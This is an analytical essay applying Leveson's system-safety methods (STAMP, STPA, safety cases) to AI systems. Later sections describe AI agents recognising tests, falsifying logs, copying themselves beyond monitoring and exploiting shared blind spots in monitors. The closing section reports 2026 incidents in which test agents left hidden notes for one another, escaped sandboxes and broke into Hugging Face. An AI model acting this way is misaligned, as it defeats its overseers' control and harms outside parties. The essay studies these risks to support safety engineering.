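A system can cause harm even when its parts are reliable, meaning that they do what their specifications require. Leveson describes such an accident at an English chemical plant in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was.

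A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so freezing the controls kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

No part had failed. The sensor, the computer and the valve all worked as designed, and a computer twice as reliable would have produced the same accident. Preventing it required a different instruction, such as "after adding catalyst, keep increasing the cooling water even if an alarm sounds". Reliability isn't necessary for safety either. A car that won't start half the time is unreliable, but its failure to start doesn't injure anyone.

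Leveson's accident model, known as STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. Its job is to keep some process within limits, which she calls safety constraints. Dobbe sets out what a controller needs:

- a goal, including the constraints it has to enforce
- a way to act on the process
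- a way to observe the process
- an accurate model of how the process behaves

Many accidents happen because the controller's model is wrong. The controller may then take a harmful action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The computer at the chemical plant failed to take a necessary action because its instructions did not account for what the reaction needed.

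The same analysis applies to managers and regulators. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in a booster rocket. Earlier flights had shown that gas was damaging the seals, and engineers had warned about cold weather. On Leveson's account, NASA's managers had received information that a control was weakening and hadn't acted on it.

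Her model also discourages investigators from settling for a single cause. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali in Colombia wanted to fly towards the Rozo radio beacon, which his chart labelled "R". He typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's failure to check his route, the mismatch between chart and computer, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven are true, but they lead to different remedies, and disciplining one pilot would not stop the next from making the same mistake with the same chart.

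Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow, as Understanding Society notes, because she thinks engineers can find many dangerous interactions and design them out. In *Safety-III* (2026), she credits her approach with much lower accident rates in aviation. But flying became safer for other reasons too, so the lower rates don't show how much her methods contributed. Her theory can also be criticized for relying on hindsight, since after any accident an investigator can name a control that would have prevented it. A better test is whether hazard analysis based on her theory finds dangers in advance that other methods miss.

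Applied to AI, Leveson's theory shifts attention from the AI model to everything around it. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in a blog post after a workshop on her methods that talk of "AI safety" mistakes a component for a system (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that developers already surround their models with input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident plans. These safeguards can interact in ways that testing each one alone wouldn't reveal. For example, a filter might remove the text that a monitor needs to recognise an attack.

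### Dobbe's seven lessons for AI

In 2022, Dobbe took seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* and applied them to AI. The right-hand column gives a practical form of each.

| Lesson | What it asks of people building or using AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole setting, as well as in the model |
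| Accidents involve people and organisations, and a chain of events can't describe them adequately | Set limits on use and make someone responsible for each limit |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to describe risk | Decide what must never happen and design against it |
| Operators' errors come from the conditions they work in | Change the screen, workload or training before blaming the user |
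| Reliable software isn't necessarily safe | Check that the software has the right task, and keep it simple |
| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk | Watch for signs that people are bypassing safeguards |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Find out why a mistake seemed sensible at the time |

Dobbe illustrates the first lesson with software that predicts crime. Its developers can adjust the model until its predictions meet some measure of fairness. But police officers still choose whom to stop, and they still make more arrests in neighbourhoods with more officers. If those arrests become the data for the next model, the bias returns. The developers can't remove it just by improving the model.

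A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows why it matters to limit where an automated system can be used. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake when a lorry crossed the road in front of it. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged. Federal investigators found fault with both drivers, but they also found that Autopilot let a driver stop paying attention for long periods and that the car's system couldn't identify a crossing lorry. One remedy is to improve the car's vision. Another is to let Autopilot work only where a mistake of this kind can't cause a crash, which protects drivers even if the vision never improves.

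The lessons also apply to slower harms. Dutch officials used software to pick out families who might be committing benefit fraud, and authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families in the scandal that followed. Some lost their homes. In Dobbe's terms, the officials could act on families but had no adequate model of what a false accusation would do to them.

Aircraft engineers combine aviation's one-in-a-billion limit with the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so the limit conflicts less with the lesson about probabilities than it seems to. AI has few parts with a known failure rate, so for now its developers have more use for rules like the one about single failures.

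### Six lessons from past disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* starts from disasters rather than from Leveson's book. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model sorts cases. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on drivers. The paper lists six "unlearned lessons", and its main claim is that organisations usually knew about the hazard before the disaster but had reasons not to act.

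| Unlearned lesson | Disasters | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations misjudge risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no power to stop a release |
| Everyone is always in a rush | Chernobyl, the submarine *Scorpion* | Talk of a race leaves little time to fix problems |
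| Managers don't want bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research into harms |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity incidents | Developers rely on filters and models that guard other models |
| Responsibility moves down to users | Uber's self-driving crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | The person who approves the output takes the blame |

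The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank may be the closest parallel for companies that test their own models. The bank's risk department ran a test, found that rising interest rates would badly damage the bank's bond holdings, and then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company could do the same by rewriting a safety test that its new model had failed.

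Boeing argued to regulators that a flight control system was safe on the 737 MAX because it had worked on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways. Likewise, a model's good behavior as a chatbot is little evidence of how it will behave as an agent with access to a company's accounts.

In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when a larger system fails. People who watch a machine do a task tend to lose concentration, so adding a human supervisor may give a company someone to blame without making the system much safer.

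These cases are better for explaining how organisations go wrong than for predicting which ones will. Many companies rush their staff and dislike bad news but never have a disaster, and the paper doesn't count them. Some of its examples are also open to dispute. The US Navy never established why *Scorpion* sank. The paper relies on accounts in which Chernobyl's operators had followed procedure. An international review in 1992 put more weight on the reactor's design than an earlier one had, but it still criticised how the crew ran the test.

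The paper is more convincing on what makes a warning effective. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* were sincere and well informed, but they couldn't stop the launch. The paper therefore recommends that organisations agree in advance which concerns will be decisive. Large internet companies already do this for reliability. They limit how often a service may be down, and a team that reaches the limit has to delay new features. But an outage costs the company itself money. When a product harms other people instead, the paper acknowledges that pressure may have to come from regulators.

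### How much a second check adds

One common response to an unreliable safeguard is to add another. Suppose two checks each miss 1 dangerous event in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same event only 1 time in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause that defeats both. This cause lets through 1 event in 1,000. Each check also misses another 9 in 1,000 for reasons of its own, so the chance that both miss an event is:

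0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

That is about 1 in 900, or nearly eleven times as many missed events as if the checks were independent. Almost all of these misses come from the shared cause. Adding a third check with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, while halving the overlap between the two existing checks would improve it to about 1 in 1,700. An engineer should therefore look for what the checks have in common before adding another.

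Safety checks built from AI models can fail together, and shared training data is only one possible cause. Companies use similar training methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. Two such models may both fail to understand a request in a rare language or a coded message. The same person may also write the instructions for both and overlook the same danger each time. If both models read the same log, a false entry misleads both. Using models from different companies would remove some of these causes, but probably not all. A simple program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount is a better addition to an AI monitor than a second model, because it doesn't need to understand the text.

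Spare parts can also introduce faults. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous events arrive at random. Suppose instead that an AI agent makes 1,000 separate attempts at something forbidden, each with a 1 in 900 chance of getting past both checks. If nobody reacts to the alarms, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about two in three. If someone stops the agent the first time either check catches it, the chance falls to about 1 in 900. In this case, responding to alarms matters far more than adding a check, although a company with many false alarms will be tempted to ignore alarms altogether. If the agent can work out what both checks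 miss, its chance of success is higher than 1 in 900 even when someone responds to every alarm.

### Goals, tests and human operators

Unlike a boiler, an AI agent works towards a goal, may recognise a test and could behave differently when it believes someone is watching. Many people worried about AI think ordinary safety engineering therefore does not cover it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* rejects the idea that AI is so new or alien that safety concepts have to be reinvented. The strongest support for this view is that human operators also have their own aims, notice inspections and behave better when their manager is in the room. Some steamboat crews weighed down safety valves, defeating a safeguard to reach a goal, and people worry that AI will do the same. Leveson's definition of an accident in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* includes intentional losses, so it already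 covers sabotage.

This reply is right that the problem isn't wholly new. Whether old solutions still work depends on why they work for people:

| Safeguard for people | Why it works | Would it work for an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked doors and limited access | People can't use what they can't reach | Often, unless the agent finds a way round the limits |
| Two people must approve an action | They are unlikely to share the same bad aim | Poorly, if both approvers are copies of one model |
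| Exams and trial periods | Past performance is some guide to later performance | Poorly, if the agent can recognise a test |
| Records and surprise inspections | People can't easily alter the record or predict the visit | Only if the agent can't do so either |
| Dismissal, prison or injury | People have something to lose | Unclear |
| Supervision | People work slowly enough to interrupt | Poorly, if the agent takes thousands of actions a minute |

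Restricting access is the safeguard that carries over best to AI, partly because it works whether an agent is careless, confused or hostile. Most other safeguards depend on facts about people that may not be true of AI.

System safety has mostly dealt with human operators who want things to go well. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that analysts should generally assume operators act in good faith. This is a sensible rule for investigating a tired nurse or a confused pilot, but it leaves out the possibility that an agent is deliberately evading control.

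The Germanwings crash of 2015 shows how hard it can be to guard against an insider who intends harm. The co-pilot, who had hidden an illness from his employer, locked the cockpit door when the captain stepped out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the hijackings of 2001 to keep attackers out, and the strengthened door stopped the captain from getting back in. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times. That rule relies on the second person not sharing the first one's intention, and nobody could assume this of two copies of the same AI model.

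Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Monitoring AI in ordinary use is a reasonable counterpart, but it carries more risk, because extra exhaust fumes build up over years, while an agent that misbehaves once may do serious damage before anyone sees the measurements.

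*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, combines the two positions. It shares its title with Leveson's book and uses her model to describe loss of control over AI. At each level, a controller needs to sense, understand, decide and act, and the essay considers how AI could interfere with each of these. An agent that falsifies its logs stops its developer from seeing what it does. An agent that copies itself to another company's computers escapes monitoring altogether. AI-written propaganda or lobbying could weaken the regulators and voters who are supposed to control the developer.

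The essay's main addition to Leveson is that AI can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy above it. It concludes that safety may then become a security problem, in which engineers plan for an opponent as well as accidents. It describes loss of control as a series of breaches that make further breaches easier, rather than a single moment. Automating AI research could contribute to loss of control even without a hostile agent, because a laboratory with fewer human staff has fewer who might object or blow the whistle.

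Two other studies also find Leveson's model useful here. Barrett (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, chose it because it already treats safety problems as losses of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it and related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. So the reply about human operators successfully defends the framework, but it gives no good reason to think that existing safeguards will be enough.

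Some people doubt that AI will become an opponent in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI like a separate species with a high degree of autonomy. If they are right, most failures will resemble those at the chemical plant, where a machine carried out a bad instruction perfectly. A company can limit what an agent can reach without settling this dispute, but it has to take a view before relying on the agent's good behaviour in tests.

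### Copies, unknown abilities and disasters nobody can repeat

A flaw in an AI model can cause the same mistake everywhere the model is installed, perhaps on the same day, whereas a human operator who misreads a dial makes a mistake in only one plant. Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024, a faulty update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and banks. *Unsafe at any AUC* says the update affected a large fraction of the world's computers, but Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of machines running Windows. The lower figure makes the example more worrying, because it means that failures in a small share of machines caused widespread disruption.

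Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can correct every copy of a model in a day, whereas retraining every pilot takes months. This helps only if the developer discovers the flaw before it does much harm. Releasing a new model to a few customers first would help with flaws that show up quickly, but it would help less with a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, or with a model that behaves well until it is widely used.

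Safety analysis also depends on knowing what each part can do. A valve manufacturer knows this before selling a valve, because it designed the valve to do one thing. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training, and users may discover others after release by giving the model new tools or better instructions. In Leveson's terms, the developer is a controller with an incomplete model of the process, so it can't write constraints against abilities that nobody has noticed.

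*Unsafe at any AUC* answers that complex software has always surprised its makers, and that a surprise isn't evidence of a new capability. This is a fair warning against reading too much into odd behaviour. But surprising behaviour from a general AI model might reveal a real capability, such as breaking into databases, which faults in ordinary software usually don't. The practical response is to limit what an agent can reach, which doesn't require a full list of its capabilities, and to repeat the analysis whenever it gets a new tool.

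The hardest accidents to manage are disasters so large that nobody could learn from them and try again. Leveson was already arguing in 2004 that engineers needed to put more effort into preventing the first accident. High-reliability organisations do this partly by studying near misses. *Unsafe at any AUC* also recommends rehearsals and "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. Some software companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to see whether the rest keeps working.

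These methods work best when small failures resemble large ones. An aircraft carrier's crew can learn from a landing that was slightly too low because a crash may begin the same way. Developers may get similar warnings from clumsy AI agents that exceed their permissions in minor ways. They would get no warning from a system that concealed its aims until it could act on them, so a long record without near misses would offer little reassurance about that danger.

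Perrow argued that society should abandon technologies whose worst accidents were both unavoidable and intolerable. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in this group, but thought society could tolerate chemical plants and aircraft and make them safer. His reasoning doesn't lead to a single verdict on AI, because coupling depends on how people use a system. For example, governments could let engineers use a model to plan repairs to a power grid but forbid them from using it to operate the switches.

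## Trials of engineering safety methods on AI systems

Once someone has noticed a danger, it is easy to write a rule against it, such as one that lets a model plan repairs to a power grid but not operate the switches. Older industries have formal methods for identifying dangers in advance, and since 2022 researchers have tried several of them on AI systems. None of these trials has measured whether a method reduced harm. Most counted the hazards that analysts found, but finding hazards improves safety only if someone acts on them.

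### Hazard analysis for a coding agent

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from her accident model. To see how it works, suppose a company sells payroll software and lets an AI agent change the live version its clients use.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the company, its clients or anyone else affected would not accept. One loss here is that a client's staff don't get their wages. Then the analysts look for hazards that could lead to a loss and that the company has some power to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a construction firm, which can put a fence around the roof it is repairing but not around the roof next door. Similarly, the payroll company can't stop a client's bank from failing, but it can prevent a hazard such as "the live software contains a change that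 nobody can quickly undo". The first safety constraint requires the opposite of this hazard, that someone must always be able to undo a change quickly.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The safety team sets rules for the engineers, the engineers give the agent tasks and approve its changes, and the agent alters the software. Test results, error reports and the agent's own account of its work go back up the chain.

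The analysts then take each order in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts for this:

| Prompt | Engineer approves a change | Engineer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The order is missing | An urgent security fix waits for approval | Nobody stops an agent that is deleting pay records |
| The order itself does harm | The change miscalculates tax | The agent stops halfway through moving records |
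| The order comes at the wrong time | Approval comes before the tests finish | The agent has already deleted the records |
| The order lasts too long or ends too soon | Approval for one change stays valid all week | The agent restarts before anyone finds the cause |

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. A stop order could come too late because the monitoring program reads the agent's logs only after the agent has finished, or because the engineer on duty needs permission from a manager who is asleep. The analysts therefore add two more constraints: the monitoring program must read the logs while the agent works, and the engineer on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone.

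As in the chemical plant accident, nothing in this example has to break for the harm to happen.

### Who has tried it, and what they found

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI products. The interviewers described STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and asked for first impressions. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods because their own reviews were often improvised and sometimes optional. But they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would try it, and they doubted that either method would suit a general model with no defined use. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

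FMEA starts from the parts of a product or the steps in a process. Analysts ask how each one could fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The multiplication can produce odd rankings. A catastrophic failure that is very unlikely and almost impossible to detect scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. A failure with middling ratings on all three scales scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so a team working in order of score would deal with it first.

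Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) went on to use both methods on text-to-image AI models in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then applied each method at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the finished product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

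For the training data, FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. In one, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. STPA also identified this problem, among 22 unsafe control actions. It showed, too, that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. FMEA missed this possible delay because it examined the filtering steps, while the STPA diagram included the two teams.

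These results show that people without inside knowledge of a model can find plausible hazards around it in a couple of working days. It's unclear how much the methods contributed, because nobody spent the same 12 hours brainstorming without them. The researchers also acknowledge that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering and that they studied only one kind of product.

The roofing example comes from later trials, in which Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three very different systems. A Dutch program predicts sepsis in premature babies and leaves the decision to a clinician. A Canadian program under development would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. The third system was again a text-to-image model. The researchers had much better access this time, including monthly meetings over eight months with two specialists in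 the technique behind the insulin program. They concluded that the steps of STPA work for AI but need adapting, more for some systems than for others. A simple statistical model is easy to describe in a control diagram, whereas a generative model is opaque and can produce an enormous range of outputs. Deciding what counts as a loss is also harder for an image model than for a plane, because people agree that a crash is a loss but often disagree about whether an image is harmful.

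*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* comes closest to the payroll example, since it analyses a coding agent inside an AI company. The researchers had no access to a real company, so they constructed a typical one from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. They listed six losses and eight hazards. One hazard was that safeguards might not match what the model can do, and one unsafe action leading to it was ordering the agent's shutdown too late.

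They first checked whether the published safety policies made sense as a design, and found around 50 points that needed completing or clarifying. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit but nobody who could cut it back. They also didn't name who held several other powers, including the power to pause a model. The companies may well have assigned these powers without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

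Another method was then used to look for ways that well-designed controls could weaken through ordinary use. Staff grant more exceptions, delete alarms that never catch anything, and review more changes with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, so several safeguards can weaken together. A reviewer may also read the agent's explanation before its code and end up checking whether the two agree, rather than whether the code is safe. Over time, the agent's own tests become part of the standard for judging its later work.

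These are good questions to ask inside an AI company, but the study doesn't show that any of this has happened. It says that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. The study dropped two early ideas, one because existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software maintenance, which suggests that the aim wasn't simply to lengthen the list.

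The closest thing to evidence of prevented harm comes from Google and concerns the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time on an STPA for five months found a set of defects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes Google as saying that finding these defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is impressive for so little work, but it is the company's own judgement, in hindsight, about what might have happened.

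A company could test whether STPA reduces incidents by using it to analyse a randomly chosen half of its AI products, then comparing incidents in the two halves over the following year. The trial would need many products, because serious incidents are rare. Counting smaller failures, such as changes that engineers had to undo, would give an answer sooner.

### Safety cases

In July 1988, a gas leak on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. British nuclear sites and major chemical plants already had similar duties. An operator writing a safety case has to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and persuade the regulator that it has dealt with those dangers, whereas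 an inspector with a list of rules can find only breaches of those rules.

A safety case has three layers. The company makes a claim, gives an argument for why the claim follows from smaller claims, and supports those with evidence. A very short one for the payroll agent might look like this:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No change by the agent can delay wages by more than a day |
| Argument | Staff will notice a faulty change within two hours and can undo it within two more |
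| Evidence | Timings from 50 drills in which engineers planted faults in a copy of the software |

With this layout, a critic can see exactly where to challenge the argument. If all 50 drills took place on weekday mornings, for example, they are poor evidence about a fault on a Sunday night.

Most published work on safety cases for frontier AI consists of frameworks, templates and sketches. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that a system is safe. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

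Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support with tests. Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in the same year. The developer lists the ways attackers could use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. A critic would check whether the tasks leave out a kind of attack that nobody thought of, and whether the model can do more than it did in the tests. Once a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer use this argument and has to make one of the harder ones.

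The first gap is a problem of hazard analysis. A company can't argue that it has dealt with every serious danger unless it has a good way of finding them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* looked at what frontier developers had published by 2025 and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. It therefore recommends using STPA to list the dangers that a safety case has to address. It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high confidence. He thinks securing the models and ruling out deliberate deception will be too difficult.

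OpenAI said in September 2026, after incidents involving its own agents, that safety cases should be required before frontier training continues. This is stricter than requiring one before release, and it calls for different evidence. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the case would have to rely on tests of earlier models and on the security of the computers used for training. The company would also have to state in the case, in advance, which results during training would make it stop.

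A long, well-organised document can also persuade people who don't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises to check whether decision-makers understand the system. A decision-maker would explain it to a colleague from memory and take 15 minutes of questions, then write a page for a production-line worker about its risks. Before seeing each result from testers trying to make the system misbehave, the decision-maker would write down a prediction and how confident they are in it.

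Another exercise borrows from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which chemical engineers go through a plant's diagram and ask what would happen if there were no flow in a pipe, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. The version for AI uses prompt words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", and the decision-maker has 90 minutes, without help from AI, to find objections that nobody has recorded. In the last exercise, someone plants two or three serious errors in a plausible safety analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are.

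Planted errors would also improve the trials of hazard analysis, because researchers would know how many faults there were to find. A count of 22 hazards is hard to interpret on its own, but researchers could compare methods by how many of the planted faults each one finds, such as 8 of 10.

### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

A safety case can include numbers, and quantitative risk assessment is the usual way to produce them. Analysts break a disaster into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to attack hospitals in some country. One attempt in 10 gets into a hospital's network, one in 5 of those reaches its critical systems, and one in 4 of those shuts down emergency care:

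20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1 shutdowns a year

That is one shutdown every ten years. If a new AI model doubled the criminals' chances of success at each of the first two steps, the rate would rise to 0.4 a year, so the model would add three shutdowns a decade. A government could compare that figure with a limit on acceptable risk.

The method's weakness is that it multiplies errors too. If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the original answer could be 27 times too high or too low. The true rate could be anything from one shutdown in 270 years to nearly three a year. Engineers calculating the risk that an aircraft part will fail can narrow the range with failure records, but the inputs for AI are often experts' guesses.

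Researchers have made the most progress with cyberattacks. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, divided several kinds of attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. It then asked experts how much AI would help at each step, and had language models imitate experts. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, this approach is feasible for cyberattacks because analysts have decades of records of real attacks.

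The same work rejects using the method for loss of control over an AI system, because there is no accepted list of steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. It does not even rank its own hazards by seriousness, because a ranking based on public documents would look better founded than it was.

Supporters can reply that a company deciding whether to release a model is relying on guesses anyway, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. The calculation can also be useful even if nobody believes the final figure. In the hospital example, halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk, so a government can choose the step that is cheapest to improve. This is a good reason to make the calculation, but it gives little reason to use the total to approve a model. Dobbe adds that a single probability can combine many different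 dangerous situations without describing any of them, and designers need those descriptions to build safeguards.

### Language models as drafters of hazard studies

Hazard analysis takes skilled people a long time, so companies are tempted to give the work to language models. Researchers already do this in part. In the coding-agent study, one language model suggested ways each unsafe action could happen, and a separate copy grouped the suggestions into types. The researchers advise readers to treat the results as candidates, because using models may have influenced which dangers they considered.

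The most striking figure on how well models do this work appears in Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a paper published in March. It says that when language models carried out HAZOP studies, only 0.19 to 0.37 of their scenarios were valid. Siddique credits the finding to Qi and colleagues, but it comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*

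Lee and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same diagram of an industrial plant and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. At least 63% of the models' scenarios made no sense for the plant. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At most about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to read all 34 to find them. The models mostly suggested procedures for staff rather than changes to the equipment.

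All four models nevertheless scored above 86% on a measure of how closely their worksheets resembled the experts'. Like the experts, the models wrote about valves, pressure and alarms, but most of the events they described were wrong. A manager who saw only the similarity score might think the models were nearly ready to work alone. The study used one diagram and models that are now old, so the exact proportions probably don't apply to current models.

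Earlier trials with STPA were also mixed:

- *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) found ChatGPT moderately useful for simple systems and worse as they became more complex.
- Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried it on a car's emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that it may be too unreliable without human intervention.
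- Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Newer models still have serious problems. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. In every case, a car drives forward or backward when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speed and people nearby vary. The models had to describe what could happen and who was in danger, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in the industry's safety standard converts those three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the car's design requirements are.

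The models were very good at identifying who was in danger, mostly scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at choosing the safety level. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that gives each level equal weight, so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. No model chose the correct level more than 53% of the time. By comparison, two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

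Asking the models to write out their reasoning, which may reassure a reviewer, made one dangerous error more common. The models wrongly decided that no special measures were needed in 41.0% of the cases requiring a safety level, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked to write out their reasoning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at exploring hazards than at rating risks. Their results only partly support this. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for describing the right chain of events for the situation. The models identified that a pedestrian was at risk but usually gave a poor account of how the car would come to hit one, which an engineer needs to know to prevent it.

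Using a model for this work also creates hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool built on language models, which its developers used to analyse the tool itself. The hazards listed included hidden instructions in the description of the system under study, which might lead the tool to leave out a danger or call it minor. Details of one customer's system could also end up in another customer's analysis. Hidden instructions are a particular worry when the system under study is an AI agent that writes some of its own documentation.

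Siddique is more concerned about the effect on the engineer. Someone who starts from a model's list tends to check its items instead of looking for what it leaves out, and may drop a hazard the model didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for review.

He illustrates this with an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and a model that would find 65%. He assumes that seeing the model's list leaves the engineer with 16.8% of the usual ability to find anything else, and that the manager allows 60% of the usual time. Together they find:

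0.65 + 0.35 × (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

The engineer and the model together find 68%, which is fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer makes a list first and the model then looks for gaps, they find about 90% under similar assumptions. Siddique chose these numbers to illustrate his argument, and nobody has measured them in safety work, so the real effect could be much smaller.

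Changing the order takes little effort, though, and a company can do it without knowing the exact size of the effect. If its engineers keep both lists, they can also count the real hazards that only the model found and those that only they found.

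## AI incidents and company responses in 2026

The published hazard analysis of a coding agent lists ordering its shutdown too late as an unsafe action. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI staff on 27 June about suspicious activity by AI agents in a test, and the people on duty decided to let the test continue. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

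This was the best documented of several incidents that year in which AI agents accessed systems without permission. Case reports like these can show how a failure happened and whether its causes resemble those of older accidents, but not how often such failures occur.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

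OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared service on the company's network. An internal team noticed the notes in late May and also saw agents reach the internet without permission. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the notes or did not understand what they meant. Their repairs incidentally deleted the notes, and testing resumed.

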